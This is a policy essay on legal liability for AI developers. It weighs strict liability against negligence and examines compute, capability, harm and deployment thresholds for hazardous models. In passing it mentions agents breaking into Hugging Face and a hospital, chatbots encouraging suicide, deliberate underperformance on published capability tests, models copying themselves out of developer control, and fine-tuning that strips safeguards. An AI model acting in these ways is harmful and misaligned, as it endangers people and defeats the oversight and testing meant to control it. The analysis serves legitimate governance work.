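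Only a subsidy for answering that kind of question would help, and a government would need the expertise to set thousands of them. Under negligence, the developer doesn't have to pay for harm from an answer that a court would consider reasonable. Ramakrishnan also expects strict liability to distort the choice of markets. A developer might sell to businesses instead of the public, which includes many people with mental-health problems, because the profit would be similar and the risk of being sued lower.

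The reply is strong for ordinary services sold at a flat monthly price. Subscribers pay the same however many questions the model answers, so the developer gains little from each useful answer but would be liable for each harmful one. The reply is weaker for services that customers pay for separately. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool will pay more for one that answers difficult questions, and the developer can use some of that money to cover its liability.

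Open weights are the hardest case for strict liability without subsidies. Developer A gives its model away, so nearly all the benefit goes to others, including defenders who use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. But the harm to strangers may be large too, and we cannot tell from a model's breadth whether the harm or the benefit is larger. Only the benefit that A's release adds should count. If people could already download a similar model, the outside benefit might be much closer to 2 than to 6, though the added harm would also be smaller.

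This difficulty is smaller for internal testing. Nobody outside OpenAI was using the prototype that broke into Hugging Face, and the public's main benefit from such a test is information about what the model can do. A strictly liable developer might run fewer tests, which would be a real loss, but it could instead isolate its tests better and keep most of the benefit.

### Can a court call the release itself careless?

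The example assumes that a court applying negligence considers only the care the developer took, not whether the developer should have released the model. Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript that this is a basic limit of negligence. On this argument, if a model does something dangerous that current science cannot predict or prevent, there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken", so the developer escapes liability.

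Ramakrishnan, who quotes the manuscript, thinks this misreads the law, because a court can treat releasing a dangerous model as a failure of care, as courts have done with the sale of some dangerous products. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a passer-by hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket creates a substantial risk on a particular ground, "then it should not be played there at all". A jury is also unlikely to sympathise with a developer that says it released a model whose behaviour it could not predict. In the chatbot lawsuits Ramakrishnan examined, no developer had tried this defence, and the developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

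If courts could do this accurately, negligence would work better than strict liability in the example. A jury that knew all the figures would find the release negligent when the outside benefit was 0 and excuse it when the outside benefit was 6, and no government would have to pay a subsidy. But the jury would have to estimate the model's benefits to everyone, which Ramakrishnan considers too difficult for a subsidy office. The jury's task is easier in one respect, because it judges a single release after the fact, but it has less expertise than the office and has just heard from the victim.

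The precedents fit extreme cases best. A drug too harmful for anyone to take clearly does more harm than good, whereas the release in the example is only moderately bad for society. The third Restatement, which Shavell quotes, notes that "claims of negligence that focus on the actor's entire activity are uncommon". Negligence can probably deter a developer from releasing a model when the release is plainly unjustified, but it is much less likely to deter the fifth unnecessary hacking test in a month if the developer runs each one carefully.

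### Proving carelessness inside a laboratory

The example also assumes that a court can tell how careful the developer was. Shavell argues that courts can check only some precautions, which gives strict liability its other main advantage. Under negligence, a construction firm may keep using an old crane if it expects that nobody could prove it needed a new one. If the firm has to pay for every crane accident, it will compare the price of a new crane with the cost of the accidents the crane would prevent, even if nobody could prove it needed one.

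The moderate care in the example might have two parts. The developer spends 1 on a documented safety test, which cuts expected harm from 10 to 8. It spends another 1 to give its staff time to follow up odd results, which cuts expected harm from 8 to 5. If courts can check only for the test, a developer that cares only about liability will pay only for the test. A strictly liable developer would pay for both, because the second 1 cuts its expected liability by 3. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes made a similar point in 1881, when he suggested that the safest course may be to "throw the risk upon the person who decides what precautions shall be taken".

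Much of the care an AI laboratory takes is hard for a court to judge. A court can find out whether a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, tested a model before release. It will have more trouble deciding whether the team was imaginative enough, or whether a manager should have taken a vague warning seriously. But a firm that fears a jury will wrongly find it negligent may take more care than the risk justifies.

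Claimants also need experts who can explain what a careful laboratory would have done. Ramakrishnan points out that many qualified people used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to their models. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. Weil sees it as a practical advantage of strict liability that the court never has to decide what reasonable care means in a field it does not understand.

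Ramakrishnan thinks people exaggerate the difficulty. A court can look at the developer's policies, test results and release decisions, and at how often the model causes harm. It does not need to explain the model's weights, just as it does not need to explain a driver's brain to decide whether a transport firm trained the driver properly.

Causation is a harder problem, because a victim suing for negligence must link the injury to the developer's carelessness. If the developer skipped a test, the victim has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or not released it. Weil argues that this will be very difficult to show because models are opaque. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the model caused the harm.

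Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax this requirement when carelessness is clear. In a 1998 federal appeal, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. This reasoning helps a claimant who has strong evidence of carelessness but does little for one who cannot find out what happened inside the laboratory. Ramakrishnan also suspects that judges who could not consider fault might become stricter about whether the model caused the harm, though this is speculation.

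Requiring claimants to prove fault has one public benefit, because their lawyers investigate and what they find may become public. In the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, the family alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A family that could recover without proving fault would have less reason to look for such facts. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making injured people prove fault. Even without that requirement, they would have a reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages.

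### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but letting some accidents count as evidence of carelessness. Courts already do this under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which applies to accidents of a type that ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. Many states have a similar product liability rule, under which a clear malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect for the case to reach a jury.

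Under the proposed rule, a victim who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned and had caused the injury could take the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury would be allowed, but not required, to find for the victim. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had probably taken reasonable care.

Courts would need to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests two tests, which courts could use separately or together:

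- the model acted much as a human agent might, and its conduct would have been a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a human had done it;
- the model violated a clear safety expectation of its users or of other people.

A chatbot that encouraged a user to commit suicide would meet either test, as would one that confirmed a psychotic user's delusion that a relative was plotting murder. A medical chatbot that suggested a plausible but mistaken diagnosis would meet neither, so the patient would have to prove negligence. This gives developers some protection for useful services that sometimes go wrong.

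The Hugging Face breach would clearly meet the first test. The attack on the hospital seems to meet it too, because the agent's conduct would be criminal if a human did it, even though the agent may have done exactly what its user asked. But we can infer little from the attack about whether Developer A was careless, because B retrained the model and C gave it tools. A court would need to limit the rule to cases where the behaviour is good evidence that the company being sued was careless.

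A malfunction rule makes carelessness easier to prove, but it does not by itself make a careful developer pay for the remaining harm. In the worked example, if such a developer was sure of persuading the jury that it had taken care, it would still release whenever its private benefit was more than 2. If it expected to lose two-fifths of the cases despite its care, it would add 2 (two-fifths of 5) to its costs and release only if its private benefit was more than 4. The stronger version of the rule could therefore work like partial strict liability, with some of the same drawbacks. Ramakrishnan concedes that the rule would bring negligence closer to strict liability, and is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions.

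### Research beyond accepted practice

Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so it matters whether a liability rule leads developers to find better methods. Weil argues that negligence does little to encourage this, because reasonable care requires only well-established precautions.

Suppose research costing 1 would produce a new safeguard that cut the remaining harm from 5 to 2 at no extra running cost. A strictly liable developer would save 3 in damages by spending 1. Under negligence, a developer that already takes moderate care would save nothing, because it does not pay for the remaining harm. Its discovery might also raise the standard of care that courts later expect of it.

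van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability gives "especially clear incentives" to go beyond what regulators require. They add that negligence can do so too, because courts often treat a company's failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. That puts pressure on developers that lag behind the rest of the industry. It does much less to make the leaders invent something new, and it is the leaders who train the most capable models.

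Strict liability would not reward developers for all the benefits of their safety research. A developer that discovers a good safeguard reduces its own liability but gains nothing from the accidents prevented at rival companies that copy the method. Weil accepts that safety research is a public good in this sense, and would support it with prizes and direct government funding. Developers also have reasons to do research apart from liability, since customers dislike unreliable models.

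### Testing and disclosure

Any form of liability can discourage a company from looking for danger. Thorough testing may help a company prove that it was careful, but it can also show that the company knew about a risk, which may expose it to punitive damages, and it may give victims evidence that the model caused their injuries. Makers of toxic chemicals have long had this incentive not to test, but regulators can require them to test their products. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious for AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do. California and New York now require frontier developers to adopt safety protocols, and California requires them to report incidents, but neither requirement is close to the testing that a drug needs before sale.

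Under strict liability, a developer would have less reason than under negligence to hide a record of missed warnings, like the ones at OpenAI, because it would have to pay even if it had been careful. It would have more reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm, because the victim would have to prove little else.

The difficulty of tracing harm to a model could affect how a developer releases it. API logs can help show that a criminal used the model, but the developer has no such record when someone runs downloaded weights. Suppose releasing the model through an API causes expected harm of 5, and victims can trace 90% of that harm to the model. Releasing the weights causes expected harm of 8, but victims can trace only 25% of it. A strictly liable developer would expect to pay 4.5 after the API release and only 2 after releasing the weights, so liability would favour the more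 dangerous choice.

Negligence can reverse this. If juries considered the API release careful and the open release careless, the developer would expect to pay nothing for the first and 2 for the second. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that strict liability has nothing to offset the advantage of being untraceable. But if juries considered open release reasonable, the developer would expect to pay nothing either way, and liability would give it no reason to choose the safer option. Better tracing would help under both rules.

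Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures also consider extra damages against a developer that injures someone if it failed to discover and disclose the incident or had not hired competent independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors who had not arranged independent investigations could be personally liable. A legislature could add these penalties to either negligence or liability without fault. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt, with independent parties checking that they do.

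### Evidence from other industries

The model predicts that strict liability will reduce accidents, but most of the evidence cited in this debate does not address that prediction. Shavell relies on "empirical intuitions" to argue that strict liability usually controls risk better than negligence.

Driving could provide a test, because drivers in France and Germany are generally strictly liable to the pedestrians and cyclists they injure, while American drivers are liable only for negligence. Shavell reports that vehicle accidents killed 5,376 pedestrians and 818 cyclists in the United States in 2015, but does not estimate how many of these deaths strict liability would have prevented. Simply comparing death rates would be misleading because the countries also differ in their roads, speeds and how much people walk. Even a good estimate would transfer poorly to AI. Few drivers would calculate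 their expected liability before a trip, whereas an AI developer can afford staff to do so, but the developer has far less accident history to work from.

Vaccines provide some evidence that liability can suppress useful products. Ramakrishnan cites the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom's finding that after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits, research flourished, several new vaccines came to market and prices partly stabilised. Vaccines fit the example with an outside benefit of 6 well, since they protect people who never take them. But these results concern supply rather than safety, and Congress created a separate compensation scheme at the same time. Regulators also check vaccines before sale, so the shield left an important safeguard in place, whereas a similar shield for AI developers would leave much less.

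A 2016 study of car recalls by Conor Dwyer Reynolds supports Ramakrishnan's point about investigation. Reynolds found that private lawyers had played a direct part in starting recalls, and argued that rules requiring claimants to examine a car's design encourage such investigation. An engineer can buy a car and take it apart. An outside expert can do something similar with an open-weight model, but needs the developer's cooperation or a court order to examine a closed one.

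Other studies that Ramakrishnan cites found that the damage a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose. If that is true of AI developers, a public finding of carelessness might change their behaviour more than having to pay a larger sum without such a finding, which would favour negligence. But one of those studies was about corporate fraud, where the victims are often the company's own customers or investors and can take their money elsewhere, which a hospital that never used Developer A's model cannot do.

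## What could mark a model or its deployment as hazardous?

A legislature could keep negligence for ordinary AI accidents and reserve strict liability for the most dangerous models or uses, but it would then have to identify them. Chemical law can set a limit in tonnes because a bigger tank of chlorine can poison more people. Nobody has found an equally good measure of how dangerous a model is. Lawmakers have mostly relied on the computation used to train a model and the size of the disaster it might cause. They could also use tests of what the model can do, or consider how a company makes it available.

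### Training compute and cost

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Most American texts set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of the two approaches by the think tank CSIS, traces the higher threshold to an executive order that President Biden issued and President Trump later revoked.

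Engineers can estimate training compute before they rent a single chip. A model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Suppose Developer A's model has 400 billion parameters and A trained it on 25 trillion tokens:

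6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The training compute of A's model is six times the EU's threshold but only 60% of the usual American one, so EU law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, while California doesn't count it as a frontier model.

The formula covers the main training run but not later reinforcement learning, which can add a lot to the total. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a developer to count the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification it carries out afterwards (according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025).

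SB 53 also requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and to favour ones that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute meets the first two criteria well, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because developers of closed models seldom publish their parameter and token counts. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented, but not always what the customer used them for. After an accident, a court could order the developer to produce its records.

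Cost is a worse measure than compute because it depends on the price of renting chips. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which would have shielded developers from some lawsuits, covers any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train or had a compute cost above $100 million. Suppose each of A's chips does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so that training takes about 42 million chip-hours. The run costs $83 million at $2 an hour and $104 million at $2.50. The same model would therefore make A a frontier developer at the higher price but not at the lower one.

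Training compute indicates a model's ability only while training methods stay the same. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given skill to a third each year, a skill that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2026. By 2027, a model could have that skill and still fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A developer can also use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. If the developer used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train the large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to train the small one, the small model would fall below both thresholds while keeping much of the large model's skill. SB 53 does not mention the compute used to train the model being imitated.

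Training compute also excludes the compute users spend when they run the model. If a model finds a working way into a server on 1% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Repeated attempts work especially well for hacking because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has succeeded. An attacker who runs a less capable model many times may therefore do more damage than one who makes only a few attempts with a model above a training-compute threshold.

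All three effects let dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold, but cheaper chips also push ordinary models above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to change the threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute. California's legislators acknowledged the opposite error in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

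Several laws and proposals also consider the developer's size. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Revenue is a reasonable guide to which developers can afford an audit, but it has little to do with how dangerous their models are. A well-funded nonprofit might give away the weights of a hazardous model and earn almost nothing.

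### Tested capability

Tests of what a model can do are a more direct guide to its danger. The AI Act regulates general-purpose models "according to their capabilities", as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) puts it. Its underlying test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it uses compute only as a reason to presume that a model has them.

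The Commission can therefore designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Under the Act, the Commission must consider the model's size, its training data, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, how autonomously it works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

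Most of these criteria measure a model's importance rather than its hazard. A popular model that drafts invoices could easily meet the business-user test. Comparison with the most advanced models is also an odd measure of danger, because the standard rises whenever someone builds a better one. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, when it may be far behind the most advanced models.

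The EU has had the legal power to check these things itself since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By February, the Commission had also moved its planned rules on the designation criteria down its list of priorities (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). For now, compute will probably be the main basis for deciding which models are classed as hazardous.

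California asks large developers to set capability thresholds for themselves and publish them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, shows what such thresholds look like. It rates a model's capability as "High" in three areas if the model could do the following:

- **Biology and chemistry:** give meaningful help to novices with basic training who want to create known biological or chemical threats.
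- **Cybersecurity:** automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
- **Self-improvement, the nearest of the three to autonomy:** help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The first two descriptions are much more informative about danger than a FLOP count. But at present the developer decides what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably" defended target. That is tolerable in a disclosure law, where outsiders can read and criticise the thresholds. In a liability law, it would let a company reduce its liability by raising its own threshold, so the legislature would have to set the test and appoint someone other than the developer to apply it.

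Even with an outside tester, a model's failure on a test proves little, because a better prompt or a different tool might have drawn out the skill. Testers can reduce this problem by switching off a model's refusals, as OpenAI did in July, but they can't eliminate it. If a high score would bring strict liability, the developer also has a reason to seek a low one, and could train the model to do badly on the tasks in a published test while leaving similar skills intact. Keeping the tasks secret helps, but a developer then can't be sure in advance which liability rule will apply to it. Any score also describes the model only as it was when tested, and people may add skills after release.

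Even if testing were accurate, Ramakrishnan's objection about where to draw the line would remain. A student's debugging tool finds flaws only in simple code, a more capable model finds them in sophisticated code, and a still more capable one can attack infrastructure by itself, but no natural boundary separates each from the next.

The ability to find flaws in sophisticated code is the difficult case because defenders also have to find flaws before they can fix them. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for strict liability largely disappears if releasing such a model helps defenders more than attackers, but whether it does is still an open empirical question.

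The objection about boundaries is the weaker of the two. Legislatures often set thresholds on continuous scales. Seveso's 10-tonne limit for chlorine works, even though 9.9 tonnes is chemically no different, because inspectors can weigh the gas and more of it is reliably more dangerous. A capability threshold also needs a quantity that can be measured consistently and that rises with the danger, and test scores meet both conditions only roughly. Two competent testers may give the same model different scores, and a model that scores higher on a set of hacking puzzles isn't always more useful to a criminal.

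As stated, the objection about justified releases would also rule out strict liability for blasting and other worthwhile activities, where such liability has always applied. AI's benefits to people who pay the developer nothing support a subsidy or a narrower rule, but mostly for skills like finding bugs. They give little support for either when the skill is designing a new pathogen, because few honest users need that help and specialists can apply for special access.

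### The harm that results

A law can wait to see what a model does instead of judging it in advance. The figures in the main American texts look similar but serve different purposes.

| Text | Deaths and injuries | Property damage | What the figures decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model bill) | 100 deaths, or 500 people with substantial injuries or illness | Over $1 billion | Whether a frontier developer must pay without fault |
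| Illinois SB 3444 (bill) | 100 people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Whether a developer can escape liability |
| California SB 53 (law) | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured | Over $1 billion | Which risks a developer must plan for and report |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October 2026) | Over 50 people killed or injured | Over $1 billion | Whether the government can block a release |

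The ARCH Act and SB 3444 are about liability. Under both, the number of deaths counted after a disaster determines what a developer owes. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is from 22 May, when the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee.

SB 53 is a regulatory law, and it uses its figures to describe a risk. A large developer must say how it would assess and reduce the chance of a single incident on that scale, and it can face civil penalties if it does not. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It follows the thresholds of California and New York and adds independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Victims cannot sue under it, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* noted before the governor signed. A lawyer who cites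 either law as a precedent for strict liability is therefore using a number that legislators chose for another purpose.

Anthropic's draft would also let the government block a model that imminently risked harm on that scale through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report such a danger, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge. In practice, the judge would be deciding whether a very large disaster was likely, since no forecaster could tell a model that will kill 49 people from one that will kill 51. TechSpot's joke that killing 49 people apparently wasn't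 a problem is therefore a little unfair.

An early California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 described catastrophic risks as those causing more than 100 deaths. A later Assembly analysis gives the figure as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The choice between 50 and 100 has no scientific basis, and the change made little practical difference, because a company that plans for an attack with 120 victims has already done most of the planning for one with 60.

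The exact threshold matters in a liability law. Suppose an AI-assisted attack kills 99 people, injures few others and leaves infrastructure and property mostly intact. Under the ARCH Act, a careful developer owes nothing. If one more victim dies in hospital, the developer is strictly liable for all 100 deaths. At $10 million a death, its liability rises from nothing to $1 billion, so both sides would spend heavily on proving whether the attack or an existing heart condition killed that victim.

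The cliff also weakens the incentive to prevent smaller accidents. Suppose the attack has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. A developer that expects it to kill 100 people should set aside $1 million for liability under the Act. A measure that cut the deaths to 99 would save the developer that whole sum, although it would prevent only a thousandth of a death on average. Preventing an attack that would have killed 50 people would save the developer nothing under the Act. Few developers could control the number of deaths so precisely, but none would have any reason under the Act to work on dangers that stay well below the threshold.

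The Act does not combine different kinds of harm either. An accident that kills 60 people and badly injures 250 others meets neither its threshold for deaths nor its threshold for serious injuries. Seveso's method of adding fractions of each threshold would give 60/100 + 250/500 = 1.1, so the accident would qualify. This would close the gap between categories, but an accident with a total just under 1 would still be excluded.

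Supporters of a high threshold can reasonably argue that strict liability should target the harm described in the ARCH Act's findings, which is too large for any victim, deployer or other downstream company to absorb or insure against. Limiting strict liability to disasters would also leave everyday services under negligence, so a developer would have less reason to make its chatbot refuse ordinary medical questions. But the Act partly defeats this aim by adding up deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so a developer could cross the threshold just because its models are widely used. If 500 million people use a chatbot and its advice kills one in five million of them in a year, the total is 100. SB 53 avoids this by requiring a single incident, and by covering only weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain other crimes, and loss of control.

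### A definition that proves itself

The ARCH Act requires a frontier AI model in addition to the death toll. The model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning, and be "capable of causing harm" of the listed kind and size.

The last condition adds almost nothing once a disaster has happened, because a model that has caused 100 deaths was evidently capable of causing them. Before a disaster, it is nearly impossible for a developer to tell whether its model meets the condition, because the Act doesn't specify a test, who should run it, or how likely the harm must be. Without a probability threshold, even a model that can write a convincing email might meet the condition, since with bad enough luck it could cause a catastrophe.

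The Act's main limit is its definition of a frontier developer, which in the draft requires a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Tsalidis does not require that run to have produced the model that did the damage, so a company that once trained a very large model would also be covered for its small ones, including any distilled from the large one. This closes one of the loopholes in a compute threshold. It also means that two companies could release equally dangerous small models, and only the one that had also trained a model above the threshold would be strictly liable. In the hospital case, the Act would not cover Developer A if the model was its largest project, but could if Developer A had trained a larger one last year.

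### The deployment

The same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on who can reach them and what they can do with them. Four features matter most:

- **Access:** whether anyone can download the weights, anyone can use an API, or only vetted customers can.
- **Safeguards:** whether the developer screens requests and can close accounts.
- **Autonomy:** whether the model answers questions or acts on live systems without a person's approval.
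- **Use:** whether it is drafting letters or controlling a power station.

Developers already restrict access to their models by topic, user and use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safeguards sent queries on some topics to Anthropic's next most capable model. OpenAI asks people who want to use its models for high-risk security work to verify their identity, and admits some researchers by invitation only. Ramakrishnan describes these steps as ways to reduce misuse, but a legislature could also use them to set liability. For a model with strong hacking capabilities, it might apply strict liability if the developer offers the model to anonymous users, and negligence if only vetted security teams can use it.

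A rule based on how a model is deployed would reward precautions directly, which a compute threshold can't do. A regulator can check much of the deployment by opening an account and seeing what the service allows. If the law accepts promises as safeguards, a developer can easily evade the rule by banning hacking in its terms of service and doing nothing else. A reseller can also pass a vetted customer's access to people the developer would have refused. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it gives everyone access, and the people who download the model then choose its tools, degree of autonomy and use, so a description written on release day can cover only the access.

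A law that covered only publicly released models would have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, because the OpenAI prototype involved was never released. Regulators have begun to address internal use. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may still apply to models they keep in-house. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use as well.

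Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, proposed a simpler approach in a November 2023 statement to a Senate forum, *AI Insight Forum* (Arnold, 2023). Developers and some deployers would be strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with no minimum number of deaths and no compute threshold. Arnold reasoned that criminals who know they are breaking the law are hard to deter with lawsuits and often can't pay, while developers have the most control over whether a powerful system reaches them. Under existing law, courts might treat the criminal's act as the real cause and not hold developers liable.

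Arnold would also impose strict liability when a model acts without human oversight, for example by copying itself out of the developer's control, altering itself or pursuing goals of its own. This rule would probably cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Arnold was more cautious about models whose weights are stolen or published. If developers are strictly liable when their weights are stolen but not when they publish them, some will publish to avoid liability for theft. But strict liability for publishing would discourage open research. Arnold suggested letting developers apply for a safe harbour, or limiting the rule to the largest developers.

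The list of attacks does not specify how much the model must have contributed. A criminal who shuts down a power grid may have used a model to find the flaw in its software, or only to correct the spelling in an email to an employee. If any use were enough, the developer would be insuring its customers' crimes, as Ramakrishnan fears. A liability law could borrow wording from SB 53, which covers "expert-level assistance" with weapons but excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, as well as harm to which the model did not materially contribute. Applying this wording to a real attack would require expert evidence about what the attacker could have done without the model. That would be slow and expensive, but the parties would have a similar dispute over causation anyway.

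### Combining the measures

Legislators often combine two imperfect tests. Requiring both to be met can exclude more harmless models, but it also excludes every dangerous model that either test misses. Anthropic's framework requires both, so it doesn't cover a small company with an exceptionally dangerous model, however much compute the company used. SB 3444 instead covers a model that meets either its compute test or its cost test. This approach can catch more dangerous models, but it also covers every harmless model that either test wrongly includes.

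Four accidents, three of them invented, show how far the measures disagree:

| Accident | Training over 10²⁶ FLOP? | Enough harm for the ARCH Act? | On Arnold's list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack with C's agent costs a hospital $40 million | No | Perhaps, as disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes, if the hospital counts as critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably | No | Probably, as self-directed behaviour |
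| A popular chatbot's mistaken medical advice kills 100 people in a year | Suppose so | Yes | No |
| A small distilled model helps an attacker make a toxin that kills five | No | No | Yes |

The toxin looks most like the dangers that strict liability has traditionally covered, but a compute threshold or a test based on the number of deaths would exclude it and include the chatbot, which is dangerous mainly because so many people use it. Negligence, perhaps with a malfunction rule, seems to suit the chatbot better than strict liability because the chatbot's answers also help many patients.

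The measures work better if each is used for a different purpose. A regulator has to know before training which companies must test their models, keep records and submit to audits. Compute is suitable for that because a company can calculate it early, and a mistake leads only to some unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection. Capability tests can then show which of those models need tighter safeguards. A court deciding who pays does not need either measure to predict harm, because it already knows what happened. It can ask whether the harm was of a listed kind and whether the model materially contributed to it.

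A liability rule applied after the event should therefore start from the type of harm and set no minimum number of victims. The existing rule for chlorine and explosives is similar. It covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, but it applies even if only one neighbour is injured. Damages would still rise with each victim.

Developers would know in advance which harms they had to pay for, much as a blasting company knows it will pay for cracked walls without knowing which walls will crack. They could still object that they wouldn't know whether a given model was covered, and Lord Goff wanted statutes to identify dangerous activities for this reason. But a developer could use its own tests to estimate how likely its model was to contribute to a listed attack. That estimate might be poor for a new kind of model, though the developer would be better placed to make it than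 the hospital.

A list without a compute threshold would also cover students and hobbyists who publish small models. Exempting them would reopen the gap that the toxin case exposes, but including them might discourage useful work by people who could never pay for a disaster. The "materially contributed" test would protect most of them from liability, because a weak model seldom gives an attacker anything that isn't available elsewhere.

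The list would still lead to lawsuits over borderline cases. Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. A national electricity network plainly qualifies, but a court might decide that a single hospital does not. If legislators want the rule to cover the attack made with C's agent, they should name hospitals in the list.

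## How far can capabilities change after release, and can a threshold allow for it?

Developer A could test only the model it released, but the hospital's attacker used a version that B had retrained and C had equipped with tools.

Four kinds of change can make a model more dangerous after its developer has measured it, and they leave different traces.

| Change | Does it show in training compute? | Does it show in the weights? |
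|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning adds a skill | Barely | Yes, in the altered copy |
| Someone removes the safeguards | Barely, or not at all | Only if the safeguards were in the weights |
| Scaffolding and tools extend the model's reach | No, though running the model may take more compute | No |
| Another model learns from its answers (distillation) | Only in the other model's training | Only in the other model |

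Fine-tuning uses so little compute that it barely changes a model's total. Researchers have run unusually long fine-tuning attacks with about 300 million tokens. The same attack on A's model, with its 400 billion parameters, would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 1/83,000 of what A used. B used roughly 1,400 times as much compute as that attack would, but A's and B's training together total 6.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still below the usual American threshold of 10²⁶.

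An investigator who can get the weights can learn more. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that reconstruct a family tree of models from their weights alone. Such a method might show that the model inside C's agent descends from A's. It could not show which tools C added, and it might not show that one model was trained on another's answers, since the two need not share any weights.

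### What fine-tuning added to OpenAI's open model

Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had skilled staff and a seven-figure computing budget but could not build such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

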